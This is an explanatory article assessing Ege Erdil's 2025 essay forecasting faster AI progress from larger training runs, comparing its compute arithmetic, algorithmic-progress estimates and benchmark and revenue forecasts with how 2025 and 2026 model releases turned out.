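# Ege Erdil's "AI progress is about to speed up": the argument from training compute and how 2025 turned out

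## The essay and its argument from training compute

*AI progress is about to speed up* is a February 2025 essay by Ege Erdil, published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that collects data on trends in AI. Many observers felt at the time that AI had improved more slowly than they expected since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Erdil argued that the main reason was that the amount of computation used to train the best models had barely grown in those two years. That amount was about to grow more than tenfold, and he predicted a large jump in ability before the end of 2025.

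Erdil was then a senior researcher at Epoch AI and the main writer of its weekly newsletter, Gradient Updates, which had started in December 2024. In *Announcing Gradient Updates*, Erdil (2024) promised pieces less formal than a paper and more substantial than a news brief. This essay fits that description well enough. It is short, with rough arithmetic and specific figures. It came out days after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its model Grok 3 on 17 February. Erdil soon left Epoch AI for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, as Fortune reported.

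Other writers were also asking whether AI progress had slowed. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, written the morning after the launch, discussed why 2024 had felt slow. In *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever?*, a freelance journalist who had forecast that the next generation of models would disappoint concluded that progress was continuing and perhaps accelerating. *Addressing doubts of AI progress* had already made part of Erdil's case. It argued that developers had begun training on the next size of cluster only in the previous few months, and that GPT-5 would arrive in December 2025 if the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4 were repeated. Erdil added a calculation of how much progress the new clusters should produce.

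### The lull and the coming scale-up

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, producing a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful product. One kind of post-training, reasoning training, uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to favour long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and it works through a problem at length before answering.

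Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a model's final training run, excluding experiments and later use. More training compute generally produces a better model. Better methods and data do too, and they let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress.

GPT-4 was trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much compute as the models before it. By Erdil's account, every frontier model available in February 2025 except Grok 3 had used about as much compute as GPT-4 or less. The best-documented case was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its developer, Anthropic, had confirmed that it cost some tens of millions of dollars to train. Erdil estimated from the falling price of computation that this bought about twice GPT-4's compute. The improvements users had seen since 2023, including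 large price cuts, therefore came mostly from algorithms and data.

Two years without growth in training compute were unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown from GPT-4's compute to 5 × 10^26 FLOP by early 2025. Seen this way, the scale-up Erdil expected was a late and partial return to the trend, and his forecast was less daring than it first looks.

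Erdil expected the new generation to train on about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that then filled the large AI clusters, and to use around 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure is easy to check. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

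That is about fifteen times the compute used to train GPT-4. Erdil thought developers might use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on these chips and would halve the training time. The models would be perhaps ten times as large as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, so at first they would cost two to three times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) and produce text at about half the speed. Reasoning training had started from a much smaller base, and Erdil thought the compute used for it might increase a hundredfold. The essay predicted a jump at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gave dated forecasts for particular benchmarks.

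### Converting compute into months

Erdil measured the gains from more chips and better algorithms in the same unit, months of algorithmic progress. If better algorithms and data halve the compute needed for a given result every 5 months, then a tenfold increase in compute, which is log2(10) or about 3.3 doublings, is worth about 17 months of progress. Adding the 10 months of ordinary algorithmic progress that remained before the end of December gives 27 months' worth of progress in 10 calendar months, compared with the 24 months that had passed since GPT-4 with compute roughly flat.

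A doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 5 months was the fast end of Epoch AI's estimates, and the group's central figure was about 8 months. The slower rate strengthens the forecast of a speed-up. With efficiency doubling every 5 months, the two years after GPT-4 brought 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 doublings, and the ten months ahead would bring 3.3 from compute and 2 from algorithms, or 5.3 in all. The monthly pace would rise from 0.20 to 0.53 doublings, making it 2.7 times as fast. With efficiency doubling every 8 months, the two years brought only 3 doublings and the ten months ahead would bring 3.3 + 1.25 = 4.6, a pace 3.7 times as fast. Total progress by December is smaller at the slower rate, but progress over the previous two years shrinks by a larger proportion, so the jump in compute produces a greater acceleration.

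The essay understates how much its comparison depends on the starting point. By Erdil's own estimate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already one doubling above GPT-4. If that doubling is counted as past progress instead of future progress, and the 5-month doubling time is kept, the two years since GPT-4 come to 5.8 doublings and the ten months ahead to 4.3. Using the full fifteenfold increase instead of the rounded tenfold raises the second figure to 4.9, still below 5.8. The claim that 2025 would bring more progress than the whole period since GPT-4 was therefore fragile, but the claim that the pace would rise was much more robust. Even on the less favourable count, the pace rises from 0.24 doublings a month to 0.43.

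The predicted acceleration also follows directly from the assumptions. If algorithmic progress holds steady and a tenfold increase in compute is added, overall progress must speed up. The rate of algorithmic progress affects only how large the acceleration should look. The prediction could still fail, because developers might not carry out the scale-up, or a tenfold increase in compute might no longer improve models as much as it used to.

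### How firm is the exchange rate?

That rate is hard to pin down. Erdil had worked on it for years, first on image recognition with Tamay Besiroglu in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), where efficiency doubled about every 9 months. The figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, of which Erdil was a co-author. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training data D, and the prediction error L on standard collections of text. To these they fitted an equation of this form:

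L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b·t)

The error falls as the model and its data grow, and it also falls over time, t, at constant rates a and b, which represent algorithmic progress. Converted into compute, these rates mean that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Erdil's figure of 5 months is near the fast end of that range.

The equation gives every developer the same quality of methods on any given date, which is untrue. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. Outsiders can't fully observe those methods, so the fit may attribute the effects of better methods to compute, or the reverse. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, wrote in Gradient Updates for Epoch AI in 2026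 that this was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", since true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's own best guess still rose, to tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

Other methods give different estimates. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that techniques shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, almost exactly the period of the lull. Over those roughly 20 months, that means compute efficiency doubled about every 7 months.

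Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments instead. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with combinations of the two. They found a gain of only 1.57-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute, and they warn that many improvements may not show up at that scale.

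The table converts these rates into Erdil's terms, assuming a tenfold rise in compute over ten months and none before it.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | Worth of tenfold compute | Predicted pace against 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2026 guess for Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months | 2.2× |
| Erdil's assumption | 5.3× | 5 months | 17 months | 2.7× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.3× | 7 months | 23 months | 3.3× |
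| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 28 months | 3.8× |
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | 18 months | 61 months | 7.1× |

The rows measure somewhat different things, so the last column is not a set of rival forecasts. But the "17 months" could as easily have been 12 or 61. At Ho's tenfold a year, the year-end total is 12 + 10 = 22 months, just short of the 24 since GPT-4. The disagreement has not narrowed since. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) needed the same rate to model AI systems automating AI research, and found that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

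Reasoning training adds to the problem with this accounting, because the 2024 study covers only pre-training. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the training compute, at least on some science and mathematics tests. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, in the middle of the supposed lull. On such tests, the field had therefore just made a jump as large as the one Erdil was forecasting, without a large scale-up. Erdil's calculation omits both this gain and the hundredfold growth in reasoning training that was still to come.

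A deeper objection is that converting compute into months assumes a doubling from algorithms is worth the same as a doubling from chips, whatever the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, removed its later refinements and measured how much more compute the weakened versions needed to reach the same error. Most individual refinements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then compared Transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers displaced after 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times the efficiency at a lenient error threshold to 29 times at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach.

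Extended to the budgets of 2023, their results account for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefit depends on size: the move to Transformers, and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) considers a hypothetical field that switches to Transformers in 2018, then builds bigger ones without ever improving the method. The equation of Ho and colleagues would still give years of algorithmic progress, because the benefit of the original switch grows with model size.

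It is unclear how far to trust this. As Ho notes, the LSTM runs stayed under 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures rely on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The 2024 study had warned that some innovations help only at scale, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which pools many benchmarks, had too little data to check this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias toward large scales as conclusively shown, but such small experiments can't support that conclusion.

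If the objection is right, the "17 months" figure is invalid, since no amount of waiting at a fixed budget would have produced the same model, but the forecast still stands. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a ceiling set by training compute. In that case, flat budgets after GPT-4 would have held back algorithmic progress too, and a tenfold scale-up would let the accumulated algorithmic improvements take effect. Progress would then speed up by more than Erdil calculated.

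The lull is evidence against the extreme version. Frontier budgets stood still through 2023 and 2024, but Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency kept improving. Better data is the most likely reason, and Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that it accounts for most of what is called algorithmic progress. Experiments by Patel and Han support this, with better data worth a factor of 12 over six years and better model recipes a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, because large models have room to absorb mediocre text. If so, some of the efficiency of 2024's compact models would not carry over to their much larger successors, and the scale-up would deliver less than the calculation implies. Nobody has tested this at a large enough scale to settle it.

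### Why spending had stayed flat

Some people concluded from two years of flat budgets that returns to scaling had diminished, since developers would otherwise have kept scaling. Erdil thought this was weak evidence, and pointed out that spending had also paused after GPT-3, before the jump to GPT-4.

Part of the reply is that developers can gain by waiting. When efficiency doubles every 5 months, a developer that waits 10 months gets four times as much from the same budget, and a big run that starts too early soon looks primitive. In the meantime, the developer can make better use of its chips by serving customers, running experiments or distilling large models into small ones (training the small model on the large one's output). The benefit of waiting cannot be the whole explanation, since algorithms never stop improving and the same logic would justify waiting forever. Erdil answers that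 the returns from refining the old generation of models eventually shrink, and a large new run becomes the better use of the chips.

The practical obstacles are easier to accept. Each tenfold increase in compute requires new hardware and software engineering, and failed runs are common. Developers also need the machines, and a cluster costs about ten times as much as the training run it hosts, because the chips last for years and the run occupies them for months. A $300 million run therefore needs at least $3 billion of equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic did not own their data centres, so they had to persuade large cloud companies to commit that money, and the cloud companies could reasonably ask to see results from earlier models first. Building the cluster then took more time. Even xAI, which moved remarkably fast, took four months to bring 100,000 H100s online. These delays hit every developer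 at about the same time, so one would expect an industry-wide pause even if scaling worked perfectly well.

One would also expect a pause if scaling had begun to disappoint and cloud companies had grown wary of paying for it. Erdil's reasons make flat spending much weaker evidence of diminishing returns, but they aren't evidence that returns were still healthy. Erdil's evidence for healthy returns was past experience with scaling and one new data point, Grok 3, which was much better than xAI's previous model and slightly better than its rivals' models.

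## Whether larger training runs produced the better models of 2025

The ideal test of Erdil's argument would be a model trained with more compute than its predecessor but otherwise in the same way. No 2025 release came close to this. Each also differed in its methods, size or amount of reasoning training, so any comparison has to separate the effect of more compute from the effects of these other changes.

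### Grok 3 and GPT-4.5

Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, roughly ten times as much as its rivals, but its lead over them was small. Interconnects noted that xAI published only four benchmark comparisons at launch. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, Grok 3 led by about 20 points, which means it won only slightly more than half the time. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by much more with a similar increase in compute.

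Erdil replied in the essay for Epoch AI that this compares two companies as well as two amounts of compute. Erdil argued that xAI's methods were behind, because Grok 2 had used about as much compute as GPT-4 and still wasn't a frontier model. The fair comparison was therefore between Grok 2 and Grok 3, which used 10 to 15 times as much compute and performed far better. Erdil expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's next base models to improve on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about as much as Grok 3 had improved on Grok 2.

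But a developer's methods can change between models. xAI was less than two years old and catching up fast, so it is a poor choice for isolating the effect of compute. Erdil admitted that some of Grok 3's gain came from catching up and thought this made the comparison "slightly overstated", but nobody outside xAI can check the size of the overstatement. Grok 3's size biases the comparison in the other direction. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), observed that Grok 3 produces text about twice as fast as GPT-4.5 and inferred that it is much smaller than the ideal size for its training compute. A smaller model is cheaper to run and easier to train for reasoning, but it loses some of the benefit of a large pre-training run.

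GPT-4.5 followed on 27 February, ten days after Grok 3. OpenAI trained it with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute but no reasoning training, and acknowledged that it was not a frontier model. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer called the release underwhelming. Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* pointed out that Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same week. That model cost tens of millions of dollars to train and performed nearly as well as GPT-4.5 even with its reasoning switched off. Hashim agreed with Erdil that xAI's methods were behind, and added that OpenAI's now seemed to be too.

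Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, was struck that o1, the company's first reasoning model, beat GPT-4.5 on most problems, and concluded that "pre-training isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". McGrew was referring to additional spending, and expected pre-training to become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning training ran out.

The test scores look better for scaling than the models' reception did. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam of graduate-level science questions where guessing would score 25%, the original GPT-4 scored 31%, GPT-4o 49% and GPT-4.5 69%. By Erdil's account, GPT-4o used no more than about GPT-4's compute, so its 18-point gain came from better methods alone. GPT-4.5's further 20-point gain came from the larger training run, helped by some further months of better methods. xAI reported a similar rise from Grok 2 to Grok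 3, from 56% to 75%. On this one exam, Erdil's prediction for OpenAI's next base model was about right.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* made a more systematic case. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Assuming Meta's methods changed little in that time, the essay fitted a line relating the models' pre-training compute to their benchmark scores and extended it to GPT-4.5's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line.

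That is decent evidence that returns hadn't collapsed, but the line is probably too flat. Meta trained the two smallest models partly on the outputs of larger ones, which makes them look unusually good for their compute and lowers the score that the line predicts for a very large model. Meta also wasn't the leader in training methods, so matching its trend was a fairly weak test for OpenAI.

GPT-4.5's price was a bigger problem than its performance. Erdil had forecast that the new models would cost two to three times as much per token. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. It announced the model's withdrawal a month and a half later. GPT-5, released in August, cost $1.25 and $10, half of GPT-4o's price for input and the same for output. The forecast was too low for GPT-4.5 and too high for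 GPT-5 because Erdil expected the large new model to become the main product, but OpenAI built its main product on a smaller model.

### How GPT-5 did more with less

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, and probably used less training compute. No earlier GPT model had used less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the arrival of reasoning training. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new techniques, they could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

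This is the same tenfold estimate that Ho cited. It comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which estimated how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Long reasoning helps most on science and mathematics tests, so it probably replaces less pre-training on tasks that depend more on broad knowledge.

Epoch attributes OpenAI's decision not to give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training to practical constraints. Reasoning training needs many experiments, and each takes longer and costs more on a large model. It also needs good practice problems, which were scarce. OpenAI was short of time as well, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Sceptics instead took the decision as a sign that OpenAI had lost faith in GPT-4.5.

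The sceptics may still be partly right. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You says OpenAI probably found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

This left 2025 without a clear example of a very large base model that also had extensive reasoning training and the best available methods. xAI came closest in July with Grok 4, which cost about $500 million to train. But Transformer reports that observers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". Grok 4 is good evidence that compute can't make up for weaker methods, but it doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic could have done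 with the same budget.

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov suggests that OpenAI probably reused GPT-4o's pre-training for o3 and later for GPT-5.1, rather than training a new base model. Greenblatt guessed that o3 was built on GPT-4.1, a slightly later model. Both are outsiders' inferences, but neither involves the kind of scale-up that Erdil described. By Epoch AI's count, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Erdil had wrongly predicted that the frontier developers' new models of 2025 would use more than ten times GPT-4's compute.

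Erdil's prediction of a jump in ability at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) counts both GPT-4 and GPT-5 as major leaps over the previous generation, and attributes the muted response to GPT-5 to the many releases in between. So Erdil was probably right that a large jump over GPT-4 was coming. But 23 of the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had passed before Erdil wrote. OpenAI had already announced o3 by then, and GPT-5's improvement over o3 was much smaller. Much of the jump had therefore already happened, and little of it came from larger pre-training runs.

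### What reasoning training bought

Erdil's second claim about compute, that reasoning training might grow a hundredfold, held up better. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Over the remaining ten months of 2025, that rate would increase compute about 300-fold.

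How much this growth improved the models is disputed. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared two ways of using more compute on a reasoning model: training it for longer and letting it think for longer before each answer. He used OpenAI's published charts of its models' scores on a mathematics competition. Letting a model think 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reasoning training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reasoning training.

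Results from later models fit the pattern. If 10,000 times more training helps as much as 100 times more thinking, then 10 times more training should help as much as about 3 times more thinking. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same performance, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support, because Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's reasoning training and infers the tenfold increase from the pattern itself.

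Ord then uses these rates to compare reasoning training with pre-training. Two earlier studies found that a 100-fold increase in training compute helps about as much as 1,000-fold more thinking. Getting the same gain from reasoning training would take a millionfold increase. By the same arithmetic, Erdil's hundredfold increase in reasoning training would equal a 4.6-fold increase in pre-training (the cube root of 100, just as 100 is the cube root of a million). That is less than the tenfold increase in pre-training that Erdil thought would drive progress.

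Epoch AI holds that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, whereas Ord's rates would make it equivalent to increasing pre-training compute about 1.4 times. Epoch's figure describes the first increases in post-training compute, when the techniques were new. Ord's slope covers four orders of magnitude, so it is probably the better guide to later growth, at least in mathematics. His conversion into pre-training compute is much less reliable, because one of the two studies behind it is about board games.

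Both agree that reasoning training gave good returns for little added compute in 2025, because it started from almost nothing. If it begins at 1% of pre-training compute, raising it tenfold adds about 9% to total training compute. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 1.8, and the one after that by 5.5. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had already used as much compute on reasoning training as on pre-training. In November 2025 Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind and might get one or two more jumps before further increases required much more total compute.

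Outsiders don't know how much compute went into reasoning training, so they can't be sure how much room remained to increase it. Ord cites a common belief that o3's reasoning training used much less compute than its pre-training. Redwood Research's Greenblatt guessed that this training used about as much compute as all of GPT-4's pre-training. Greenblatt also thought that further growth was limited more by the supply of practice problems than by the supply of chips.

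Some of the improvement came from using more compute for each answer rather than from training. In one comparison of two Claude models, Ord found that most of the gain from reasoning depended on chains of thought about 30 times as long. The developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer. Erdil counted only training compute and better algorithms, so his calculation leaves out that spending.

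### Experiments instead of one large run

Developers got their new clusters in 2025, though most didn't use them for giant training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore had enough chips for the run Erdil described, which would have used 100,000 H100s for 90 days. That run would have occupied a quarter of OpenAI's chips at the start of 2025, but only about 3% of the computing available over the whole year, assuming steady growth.

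A run of 10^27 FLOP would have kept to the old pattern of a hundredfold increase per GPT generation, but by You's estimate it would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute had gone to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its flagship model probably shrank. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that developers want to be sure their methods are right before committing a large amount of compute to a single run.

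The new clusters quite plausibly improved models mainly through these experiments. Developers needed much trial and error to make reasoning training work, and in May 2025 Redwood Research's Greenblatt judged that most of the previous two years' progress had come from better algorithms. Greenblatt estimated that a new model trained with the latest methods on GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than o3. The evidence is circumstantial, though. OpenAI's research budget and its models' abilities rose together, but nobody outside the company can say how much a given number of experiments contributed.

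If this is what happened, more chips did speed up progress, but they did so by making algorithms improve faster, and the improvements arrived in many smaller releases rather than in the one large gain, worth 17 months, that Erdil calculated.

The two are also hard to separate. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's compute should then count towards the smaller model's. GPT-4.5 might have been useful in this way even though OpenAI soon withdrew it.

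### The return of large runs in 2026

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a year later. In *Welcome to the AGI era*, Franzen (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark describing it as the company's largest training run. It was also the first run in which OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for pre-training at Stargate, its data-centre project. 吕 (2026) places the run in Texas in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

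Erdil had expected that number of chips in 2025, although these were probably a newer generation. If each was about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, 100,000 of them running for 90 days at the same efficiency would deliver about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI has not published the actual figure.

Clark said that tests during pre-training showed a larger jump from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to Astra than from Sol's predecessor to Sol. The first independent scores show a modest gap. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists Astra at 166 in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The contribution of compute is no easier to isolate than in 2025, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

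Anthropic discloses less, so outsiders estimate model size from prices and speed. Claude Mythos was priced at roughly five times Anthropic's previous model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd took this as a sign that it was about five times as large, and thought an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its abilities. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison guessed from its speed, price and knowledge that it might be the largest model yet from any company. Price is only a rough guide to size, since developers also change their margins. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15, so the two- to threefold rise that Erdil forecast came about a year late.

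Large pre-training runs have therefore returned, at least at OpenAI and very probably at Anthropic. It is less certain that any has reached 10^27 FLOP. You did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027. Nesov estimates from the hardware available to developers that the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, with Claude Mythos 5 the most likely example. That would be around four times the size of the runs Erdil expected in 2025.

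## The forecasts for the end of 2025 against the results

Most of the forecasts in Erdil's essay concerned what AI would be able to do by 31 December 2025. The rule behind them was that models would come close to solving the kinds of task they already showed some skill at, such as programming, mathematics and short creative writing. They would lag in two abilities that had improved little since GPT-4: agency (carrying out a plan and adapting it as circumstances change) and coherence over long tasks (keeping track of the goal and of what has already happened).

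In the essay for Epoch AI, Erdil also expected small improvements in the lagging abilities of planning and recovering from mistakes to add more revenue than the mathematics and programming skills that AI companies like to demonstrate.

### The argument from evolution

Erdil expected agents to lag because of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement for perhaps a billion years but abstract thought for less than 100,000, which is why reasoning feels difficult to people.

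Erdil (2024) expanded this argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which would take roughly 100 terabytes to describe, but the human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes. The genome therefore can't contain a person's knowledge, so evolution must have shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning instead. By age 30, a brain has performed about 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Frontier models use at least as much computation in training and far more data, so where people still outperform them, people must have better learning algorithms. Evolution should have produced the best of these algorithms for skills that are very old and very useful for survival.

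People vary little in the skills that evolution has optimized most, such as basic muscle control. So, as a rough rule, AI should first master the skills in which the best people far outdo the average person, such as research mathematics.

The step from perception and movement to agency is the weakest part of the theory. Erdil's February essay justified it by noting that animals had agency and coherence long before people could reason about mathematics. But the December essay had listed much of senior management among the work AI might take over early, because running a large organisation is new in evolutionary terms and people differ enormously in how well they do it. Management is largely planning and following through over long periods. The theory can therefore make long-term agency look hard or easy for AI, depending on whether the example is an animal hunting or an executive running a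 company.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it, and that it seems true only because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard task for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Narayanan suggests that a lack of quick, accurate feedback may limit machine reasoning more than anything in biology. A chess program gets immediate feedback on whether it has won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments. For 2025, this explanation makes many of the same predictions as Erdil's, since code and mathematics are easier to check than long projects. The two explanations differ on short computer tasks that a script can check, which provide plenty of feedback but still require agency.

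### Scores and revenue

The table includes the concrete tasks that Erdil named as well as the numerical forecasts. "Unscored" means that general benchmarks can't settle the forecast.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Too high |
| 75% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | Much too high |
| Superhuman at competitive programming | First at the ICPC finals, second at an AtCoder final | Mostly right |
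| OpenAI revenue of $12 billion for the year | $13.07 billion | Slightly low |
| OpenAI revenue of $4.5 billion in the last quarter | About $5.2–5.4 billion, inferred | Low |
| Agents reliably book a restaurant online | Similar bookings demonstrated, reliability doubtful | Half right |
| Agents reconstruct chess-engine ratings and screen SEC filings | No direct test | Unscored |
| Agents can't finish most Steam games | Finished Pokémon games only with purpose-built software | Right |
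| AI can't develop a game that sells over $100,000 on Steam | Probably unable to make even a very simple one | Right |
| AI can't write a compiler for a language like Rust | No direct test | Unscored |
| Agents can't repair a user's computer or edit video | No direct test | Unscored |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Models made about half the gain Erdil expected, measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Models made about a third of the expected gain there, measured from o3's reported score of 24%.

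Both forecasts started from scores that were too high. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) excluded o3's software score because OpenAI had counted the best of five attempts, and put the record at the end of 2024 at 62%. On FrontierMath, o3 never scored above 18.7% in Epoch AI's own tests. Measured from these lower starting points, models made about two-thirds of the expected gain in software and two-fifths in mathematics.

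The 90% forecast implied that models would solve all or nearly all of the benchmark's valid problems, since Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty. Epoch also found that the models it had tested had together solved 87%, so flawed questions don't explain why the best single model reached only 81%.

The FrontierMath miss is more instructive, because 75% was a sensible guess. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a model that solved every problem below research level would score about 75%. A later analysis for Epoch AI, whose author had also expected a score well above 50%, found that these levels do not match how difficult the problems are for models, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without proving it. It also found that forecasters had given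 too much weight to o3's result, which raised the record from 2% to about 25% within about a month of the benchmark's release.

Erdil's forecasts assumed a generation of much larger models, but most of 2025's leading models weren't much larger. The two misses therefore don't show what a tenfold scale-up would have achieved. Reasoning training and better methods didn't make up for the smaller scale-up on these tests.

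The results also fit poorly with Erdil's views on forecasting. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argued that extrapolating past progress works best for skills AI already has, and that reasoning from the brain and evolution works better for skills it lacks. AI could clearly already do some software problems and mathematics, but Erdil's forecasts for both were too optimistic.

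Erdil's forecast for competitive programming was more accurate. He thought AI might become superhuman "by a significant margin". In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the leading university contest, and the best human team solved 11. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had come second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the heuristic final of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Competitors in that final have ten hours to improve their solution to one optimisation problem. Neither result supports a significant margin, but the forecast was close.

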